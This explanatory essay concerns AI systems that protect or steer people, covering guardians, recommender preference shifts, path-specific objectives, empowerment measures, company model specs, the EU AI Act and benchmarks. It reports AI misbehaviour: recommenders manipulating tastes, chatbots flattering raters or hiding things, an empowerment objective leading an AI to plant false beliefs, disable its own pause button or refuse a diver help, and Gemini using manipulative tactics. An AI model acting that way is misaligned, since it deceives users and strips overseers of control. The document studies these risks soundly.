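She made 99.975 per cent of the money herself, but if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million. Suppose another AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she is going to earn, and she makes $999,750 on top of it. That gift is 4,000 times as large as the first AI's $250, yet Yudkowsky suggests that it interferes with her life less, because every dollar she earns adds to what she has. The table extends his example to other amounts she might earn.

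| She earns | Top-up to $1,000,000 | Total with top-up | Total with flat gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The example suggests a general way to measure how much a person's choices matter: by how much the outcome changes when the choices change. If she earns *e* dollars, the top-up leaves her with *e* or 1,000,000, whichever is larger, and the flat gift leaves her with *e* + 1,000,000. Working hard instead of doing nothing adds $999,750 to her total under the flat gift and nothing under the top-up.

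Yudkowsky considers the objection that the outcome still depends on the woman, because once the AI has given her $250 and left, she will end up with only $250 if she stops working. He answers that the AI chose the sum by predicting what she would do, and would have given her more if she had been the sort of person who would stop. He compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides how much money to put in a box based on what it expects someone to choose.

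The AI might also give her the flat million because it has calculated that this will bring her to exactly $1,999,750, its target. Her bank statement would look the same, but the AI would again have chosen how much she ended up with. Yudkowsky accepts the odd consequence that people may care about how an AI reached its decision as well as what it did. He would not mind who cured cancer, but he does not want an outside agent to "optimize" his own life too hard. A commenter proposed the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. An auditor could partly check this by comparing many people. If the gifts shrink as earnings rise, the AI is probably topping people up.

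Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should help people by giving them a world with better background rules, stable and simple enough to understand and use. He got the idea from the law, where following precedent makes rulings predictable, so that people can plan. His other example is gravity. Because gravity has no exceptions, people learn how it works and build better aeroplanes instead of praying to it to spare one. If an AI judged every case on its merits, people might spend their time pleading with it.

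But good rules may not be simple. One commenter feared they would be so complicated that following them would amount to living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky admits that existing law already does badly by his standard, because no one can know all the regulations.

### A floor under catastrophe

A guardian is more like the AI that tops people up than the one that gives everyone a flat sum, because it acts only to stop events from falling below some level. Choices keep their full effect above this floor but have none below it, so a man who plans fifty murders achieves no more than one who plans a single murder.

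How much people lose from this depends on how high the floor is. If the AI topped people up to $10,000 instead of $1,000,000, about 99 per cent of what the woman can earn would still add to her total. A guardian sets a low floor if it prevents only massacres and a very high one if it prevents every broken marriage. Yudkowsky's point about rules also applies here. People can easily plan around a ban on killing, but the night-watchman proposal's duty to stop unfair bargaining would be less predictable, because nobody can be sure what the AI will judge unfair.

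The measure should also count the choices that murder victims would have gone on to make. If the guardian catches a twenty-five-year-old rival, the pusher cannot carry out one choice, but the rival may go on making choices for another fifty years. A guardian could therefore make people's lives depend more on their own choices, even though it stops some choices from taking effect. This is a better argument for the guardian than the claim that freedom does not matter much.

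A floor that blocks only the worst outcomes can still change the choices it leaves open. Suppose the guardian also prevents people from accidentally killing themselves, and quietly catches any diver about to hit the rocks. The islanders can still dive as often as they like, but the singers honoured divers for risking their lives, and diving no longer carries that risk. Choosing to dive still leads to a dive, but the choice has lost much of its point. A guardian that stops only harm to others would avoid this loss for divers, but not for soldiers, whose danger comes from other people.

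### Is what remains trivial?

The measure also doesn't account for how important a choice is. Raz's man in the pit can sleep at noon if he decides to. Almost all his decisions take effect, but almost none of them matter. If a guardian left people with choices like his, it would be little comfort that those choices took effect.

An AI that stopped only the worst acts would leave people many serious choices, including moral ones. They could still choose whom to marry, what to believe, what work to do and whether to have children. They could found a town or ruin a business. They could also lie, break promises, betray friends and neglect their parents. The AI could also help someone like the woman in Raz's example, who is hunted by an animal and can think only about escaping it. If the AI kept the animal away, she could think about something else.

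An AI that stopped the worst harms would still remove some choices that people admire. Hiding a family from a death squad and refusing an order to fire on a crowd are among the best things people have ever done, and nobody could do either if the AI had already disarmed the soldiers. But it would be perverse to keep death squads so that someone could be brave, and the family in hiding would surely rather be safe than inspire others. People would have to show courage in smaller ways, such as telling a friend an unwelcome truth.

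The danger is that the AI will start preventing less serious harms too. After ending murder, it might prevent serious injuries, then failed businesses, then quarrels. Each step removes something painful, and no single step seems to leave people with little worth deciding. If the AI went on long enough, though, people would be choosing between outcomes it had already made almost equally pleasant. They would resemble the man in Joseph Raz's example, who is trapped in a pit with enough to eat but has only trivial choices to make.

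### Carelessness when rescue is certain

Help can weaken people even if their choices still have effects. Yudkowsky worries that people will stop using their own strength once they believe help is completely reliable. His example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who could still do many things but does not need to do much. He adds that not every such child turns out badly.

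On the island, divers might stop checking the tide if they knew the guardian would catch them, and parents might stop teaching their children to swim. Governments could become careless too. A president who was sure no quarrel could end in war might regularly insult a neighbouring country to please voters. The islanders might also disband their own cliff patrol, and then nobody would know how to run one if the guardian failed or its makers retired it.

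Defenders can reply that people already live under laws and rescue services and still take care. Sailors know about lifeboats but check the weather anyway, and people who live near a fire station don't usually leave pans burning on the stove. Nobody suggests abolishing ambulances to make people drive more carefully. Persson and Savulescu note that most people are glad when the police prevent a terrorist attack.

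This reply is good but incomplete. Sailors know that lifeboats sometimes arrive too late, whereas a guardian that never failed would be new. The AI could pretend to be less reliable than it is, but Yudkowsky doubts that this works well, and says it did not work for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he objects to that too, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

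A better answer is that a guardian can prevent the worst result of a choice without removing all its other consequences. If it only keeps divers alive, a careless diver may still break her leg, pay for her treatment and miss the harvest. The man it stops on the cliff can still go to prison. Most reasons for being careful concern things well short of catastrophe, and a guardian that prevents only catastrophes leaves those reasons in place. Carelessness is a more serious worry with war and engineered viruses, where catastrophe is almost the only reason to be careful. The islanders could keep their own patrol and practise without the guardian's help, but it is hard to take drills seriously for fifty years if nothing ever goes wrong.

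### When the AI changes the chooser

Cultural steering, by contrast, leaves people's options in place. The AI that chooses the island's songs doesn't limit how badly a choice can turn out. If a woman in year thirty decides to dive, she dives, and if she misjudges the tide, she dies. Measured by how much outcomes vary with choices, she is entirely free, and slightly freer than people whose guardian catches murderers.

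The measure covers only what follows from a person's choice, so it misses what is wrong with the songs, which influence the choice itself. Frankfurt's argument doesn't defend the AI here either. Jones remains the author of his act because Black never intervenes, but the AI uses the songs to influence people every day. Harris imagines a God Machine that concludes that sight leads people into temptation and makes all future children blind. Those children would not know what they were missing. The islanders born after year one lose much less than their sight, but they are no better placed to notice the loss.

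The measure works better on the island as a whole. Suppose the AI is determined that nobody will admire the dive in year thirty and adjusts the songs to ensure this. In year twelve, a schoolteacher persuades fifty of her pupils that the dive is magnificent. The AI promotes a few more ballads about growing old by the fire, and by year thirty the pupils have lost interest. The outcome is the same as if she had never taught them. She is like the woman who earned $999,750, because the AI had already settled the total and would make up any difference. A fixed, published rule for ranking songs would also have influenced the island, but it would not have changed in response to her, so persuading her pupils would have affected the outcome.

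## How an AI could be trained and instructed not to steer

An AI can change people even if nobody asks it to. Suppose a service picks two stories for a reader, one after the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, her enjoyment is 0.6 for a quiet story and 0.5 for an angry one. Reading one angry story gives her a taste for them, which raises her enjoyment of any later angry story to 0.9.

Two quiet stories give the reader a total enjoyment of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and two angry ones give her 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. A system that maximises her total enjoyment will therefore start with an angry story, although she likes it less than a quiet one, because it makes her easier to please. Its designers may never have thought about anger, and would see only that readers liked the second story very much.

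A system that considered only the next story would choose a quiet one both times. A system that plans further ahead gains more by changing the reader, because the first angry story loses 0.1 once and adds 0.3 to every story after it. But short-sighted systems have their own faults. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which pleases people now but makes them trust the service less later. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further can learn to avoid it.

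### Putting a price on changed tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, want companies to estimate how a recommender would change its users before they release it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on records of what a service showed people and what they picked. The model learns to infer people's tastes from their choices and to predict how those tastes will move.
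2. Use the model to simulate users under the new recommender.
3. Compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the service showed items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.
4. Train the recommender to choose items that score well by people's current tastes, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random items.

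The test used simulated users because nobody can directly observe real people's tastes. The simulated users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by moving them toward those tastes. The table shows how well the chosen items scored over ten rounds when judged by each set of tastes.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes with random items |
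|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty scored highest when judged by users' current tastes, but slightly below zero when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which would matter to a company that depends on advertising. The improvement in the other columns is also less surprising than it looks, because they trained the penalised recommender on those same scores.

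A real company would have to rely on the model's estimates of people's tastes. When the researchers trained recommenders in simulation, the penalised one still scored higher on these estimates. But the estimates overrated the unpenalised one, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor relying on them would have identified the worse recommender but could not have accurately judged the size of the difference.

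A penalty also reduces the system's incentive to change people without removing it. Suppose the story service scores stories by adding the reader's enjoyment at the time to their value by her original tastes. Two angry stories then score 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4, which ties with two quiet ones at 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. If the angry story had raised her later enjoyment to 0.95 instead of 0.9, the angry pair would have scored 2.45, and the system would have changed her despite the penalty.

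### Removing the reason to change someone

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove any reason an AI has to steer people. They call part of the world "delicate" if deliberate action could easily damage it and people can't easily say what it should be like. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. In their method, designers train the system to ignore any benefit it could get by changing the delicate part.

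In the story example, the reader's tastes are delicate. The service still counts how much she enjoys each story, but it scores later stories as though her tastes had not changed. Two angry stories are now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, against 1.2 for two quiet ones, so the service has no reason to begin with an angry story. This holds however much she would come to love angry stories, because the score no longer includes that gain.

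Such a system does not try to preserve the delicate part. In one test, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, and its objective gives it no reason to pull them out.

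The closest thing engineers have to a rule about an AI's aims is to treat some things as delicate, so that the AI gets no credit for results it achieves by changing them. If the island's AI had the task of reducing deaths, its builders could treat the islanders' admiration for the dive as delicate. The AI would then have no reason to save lives by choosing songs that made the dive unfashionable, though it could still stop the pusher. The rule would not restrain builders who wanted to end the dive, because they could leave admiration unprotected.

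### Side effects

An AI with no reason to change people may still change them, which in the terms used for culture is change without steering. Suppose the reader's taste for angry stories had started at 0.65. A system with a path-specific objective would choose an angry story because she likes it better than a quiet one, and her taste for them would still rise to 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They tested this with a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose at random, and they drifted faster with an accurate recommender because it showed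 users the same topics more often.

Political preferences may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. In persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI had faded months later, which gives this idea some support. It is less clear that a child's preferences would be stable if one service supplied most of her stories.

To score a long series of stories, the method's designers also have to work out how a reader whose tastes developed through one history would have enjoyed stories from a different one. No experiment can settle this directly, because the designers can observe her in either history but not in a mixture of both. Beyond a single step, they have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions.

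### Which of a person's tastes should count?

People's tastes also change without AI, so it is not obvious that a system should score everything by a person's original tastes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring in their 2024 paper. The table applies four of them to the story example, assuming that the reader's enjoyment of quiet stories stays at 0.6. The column for random drift uses the tastes she would have on average if the service picked stories at random. She would have an even chance of reading an angry story first, so her average enjoyment of a later angry story would be 0.7.

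| Stories | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Random drift | Tastes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, quiet | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Quiet, angry | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Angry, quiet | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Angry, angry | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Scoring the system by a reader's tastes at the end gives it the most freedom to change people, because the score ignores the reader's original view. Many companies train chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies, which Carroll and colleagues think is similar. A chatbot can earn a good rating by giving a good answer, but also by flattering the rater or hiding something.

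Random drift seems more neutral, but it leads to recommending a quiet story followed by an angry one. For a reader who has just finished a quiet story, enjoyment of the angry one would be only 0.5. The plan suits the average tastes of two readers she might have become, but neither reader would have those tastes.

Judging outcomes by a person's original tastes gives the result most people would want here, but it can also trap the person. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers record his preferences, a system that serves those preferences will keep feeding him conspiracies. If he recovers by chance, it will push him back. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system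 that scored everything by his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him from quitting.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as happy with what it does as with it doing nothing. In the story example, suppose doing nothing means the stories arrive at random. On average, the reader would accept at most half angry stories with her original tastes, and at least half once she had come to love anger. The service can satisfy both versions of her only by offering an equal mix, which is no better than choosing at random.

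They conclude that each of the eight rules either encourages influence people would object to or prevents the AI from doing much. Even knowing exactly what people want at every moment would not solve the problem, because someone has to decide which moments matter. They remain cautiously hopeful, since people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

The paper leaves changes in a whole society's values to later work, though it suggests that similar mathematics could describe them. The island example shows one difficulty with applying the mathematics to a society. An AI could score its songs by the tastes people had in year one, but most of the people who hear the songs in year thirty had no tastes then. Scoring by their grandparents' tastes would treat the grandparents' culture as the correct one.

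### Protecting options instead of tastes

Some researchers avoid the question of which tastes count by having the AI protect a person's ability to affect what happens, whatever she wants. They call this ability empowerment. The usual definition, from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*)

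Here *A* is her action and *S* is the later state. *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits an observer would learn about the state when told the action, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum covers every way she might choose among her actions.

Suppose an islander can sail, heal, sing or dive, and each always leads to a different result. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI fences off the cliff so that she can't dive, three results remain and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the AI brings about the same result whatever she does, her empowerment is zero.

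Now suppose the AI has used songs to make her long to sail instead of dive. She can still do all four things, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. Preserving her empowerment protects her options, but the measure doesn't depend on whether her desires are her own.

An AI that maximised people's empowerment over a lifetime might have a reason to choose the songs. A diver who dies at twenty can affect nothing afterwards, so preventing deaths would increase lifetime empowerment. A fence would prevent them, but it would reduce every islander's empowerment by about 0.42 bits. Ending the dive by changing the culture through songs would save the same lives without reducing anyone's empowerment, so it is the better policy by this measure.

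### Building AI systems that empower people

Empowerment is hard to calculate outside toy examples, so much of the research is about how to estimate it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to increase people's control over their surroundings, so that they could help without knowing people's goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended this to more complicated tasks. It measures "effective" empowerment, which is how much influence a person's actual behavior has on later events, rather than the most influence she could have.

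They tested it in a video game in which a simulated cook and an AI helper prepare dishes together. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new helper, 69 with a helper that moved at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's goals. The new helper also did best in the other two kitchens. In one of them, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead because that gave the cook's action more effect. In the cramped kitchen, the random helper outscored the one that inferred goals, which suggests that the rivals were not very strong. The tests also involved no real people.

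Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well a person does on average across all the goals she might have. One assumption is that these goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. A real person has particular goals, and some of them close off options. Parents of a new baby have fewer choices of holiday, and the researchers warn that an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason. They add that anyone could reverse the objective and use it to disempower political opponents.

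Effective empowerment depends on behaviour, so it might reflect some of the songs' effect. An islander who is equally likely to do any of four things has 2 bits of effective empowerment, but if she never considers diving and chooses evenly among the other three, she has 1.58. If she then took up knitting and chose it as often as each of the others, she would be back at 2 bits, even though she still never considered diving. An AI could also raise the figure by making her behave more erratically, because effective empowerment measures how varied her actions are, not why she chooses them.

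Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. Their measure counts how many possible goals a person could achieve, allowing for her mistakes and for what she knows. If *V* is her chance of achieving a goal, her power in bits is

*W* = log₂ (sum of *V*² over all possible goals).

A person who can be sure of achieving any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, so four such goals again give 2 bits. Squaring the chance of achieving each goal favours reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 0 bits.

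The AI adds up everyone's power in a way that favours people who have little. In this total, taking away a person's last either-or choice always outweighs giving any amount of power to someone who already has at least one such choice. The AI also has reason to avoid overwhelming people with options. With one plausible setting for how well a person copes with choice, it would offer her about six. It would ask her to confirm irreversible orders but would eventually obey them.

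In the paper's only experiment, a simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The AI did not know the person's goal, but in all five runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham also derived less welcome behaviour from the same objective. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. On the island, it might convince everyone that their neighbours were more trustworthy than they were, so that they cooperated. An objective intended to protect people's power would then produce hidden influence on their beliefs. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for such deception. The AI might also disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful. And it would give a person the means to harm herself only if it thought she most probably would not use them that way, so it might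 refuse to help a diver down the cliff path once she had made up her mind.

Newer work has moved toward real users and larger groups. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that fills in text a language model can predict with high confidence and stops when the next step becomes uncertain, leaving the important design decisions to the programmer. The 18 participants in a study preferred it to a rival assistant 78 per cent of the time. This division of labour suits code better than writing about culture. If an islander were describing her festival, the most predictable sentence would often be generic, and the assistant might fill it in where she would have described much of what makes the festival hers.

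*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an assistant that empowered its user took power away from a bystander. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore proposes an objective that combines people's power across a population and over time, using rules drawn partly from welfare economics. Its AI needs a model of how people behave given their goals, but not of where those goals came from, so it too could treat an islander as fully empowered even if the islander's wishes came from the AI's songs.

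### The rules that companies write for their models

Companies also give their AI systems written instructions about influence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says that if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. For example, a diver who asks Claude for tide tables should normally get them. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing and to encourage only reliance that they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want a programming lesson, but Claude should give one if she has said that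 she wants to learn.

They want Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. They add that Claude is probably manipulating a person if it would be uncomfortable telling her how it was influencing her, or would expect her to be upset if she found out. The island's AI would fail this test in year one but might pass it by year thirty, because many islanders would no longer mind being influenced this way.

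The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers many of the same topics. Its rules on truth-seeking forbid a model to steer users toward its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. This description fits the songs well, since every song is genuine and the AI influences people by playing some songs less often. The *Model Spec* also instructs models not to encourage people to withdraw from their friends and families or to depend on the AI emotionally.

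An AI might also steer on someone else's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines within boundaries that OpenAI sets. This supports autonomy when a user wants a blunter assistant or one that argues for a single side. But if a music company wanted to end the dive, that would be the company's agenda, not the model's, so it matters a great deal which rules a developer can override. OpenAI also promises not to allow the use of its models for large-scale manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy", and this would apply to the music company too.

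Both documents address effects on society as well as on individuals. OpenAI promises not to let its models erode people's participation in civic life. Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people reason well by their own standards, to support healthy public discussion, and to be wary of making the world less diverse. The request about diversity is the closest either document comes to a rule about culture, and it covers accidental changes as well as deliberate ones.

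Such a rule would be hard for Claude to follow, because it usually sees one conversation at a time. Suppose ten thousand islanders ask whether they should dive, and Claude gives each of them a fair answer that leans slightly toward caution. No single answer makes the islanders' culture less distinctive, but all of them together might, and Claude cannot see that combined effect. Anthropic can see it, so a rule about culture has to apply to the company as well as the model.

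Publishing the rules at least lets other people hold a company to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as part of an effort to build AI that more people can understand and help shape. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says Anthropic's openness could have been more meaningful, because the constitution explains little about how Anthropic uses it in training or about any more specific guidelines the company may add. He also thinks it avoids hard questions, such as what Claude should do if loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to public trust.

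### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Companies can rewrite their own rules, but they cannot rewrite the law. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if a case meets all of these conditions:

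1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. It aims to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

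Most everyday influence falls below these thresholds. A banner on a food app that gets a hurried customer to order the wrong dinner may be manipulative, but it does him no significant harm. The story service would probably fall below them too, unless its angry stories led to something worse than a taste for more of them.

The islanders can hear every song, so none is subliminal. A regulator could argue that choosing the songs in secret is purposefully manipulative and impairs people's ability to make an informed decision about the dive. But fewer young adults die as a result. If the law measures harm mainly by injury, illness and financial loss, the AI has prevented harm, and the ban does not apply. The Act treats manipulation as a way of hurting people, so it gives little protection to someone who objects that an AI improved her without asking.

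The neighbouring island's songs, which teach young people to despise their elders, come closer to meeting the conditions. They do damage, and the Act protects groups as well as individuals. A regulator would still have to identify decisions that people would not otherwise have made and connect them to the harm. This would be hard after thousands of songs had each changed attitudes a little over ten years. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover such a campaign if a government ran it as a weapon.

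### Do AI systems follow the rules?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. It covered six kinds of behaviour, including whether an assistant avoids manipulating a user's values, encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best across the six but worst on avoiding value manipulation, so a good average can hide a weakness in the behaviour most relevant to steering. Language models wrote the users' questions and graded the answers, and the tests predate the January 2026 constitution.

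*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from six developers followed the developers' own published rules, and reported compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. Instructions given for a single task can fail too. In the Google DeepMind studies, Gemini used some manipulative tactics despite being told not to deceive anyone. Anthropic's study of real conversations looked for signs of disempowerment, so it does not measure whether the model followed its rules.

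These tests all grade replies or conversations one at a time, so they cannot show whether a model follows a rule against making the world less diverse. To test that, a company would have to ask its model the same questions thousands of times, in different languages and on behalf of different people, and measure how much the answers vary. It could then compare them with the answers people in each place give without asking an AI. On the island, for example, an auditor could ask the model a thousand times for a story about a brave young woman and count the stories in which she dives.
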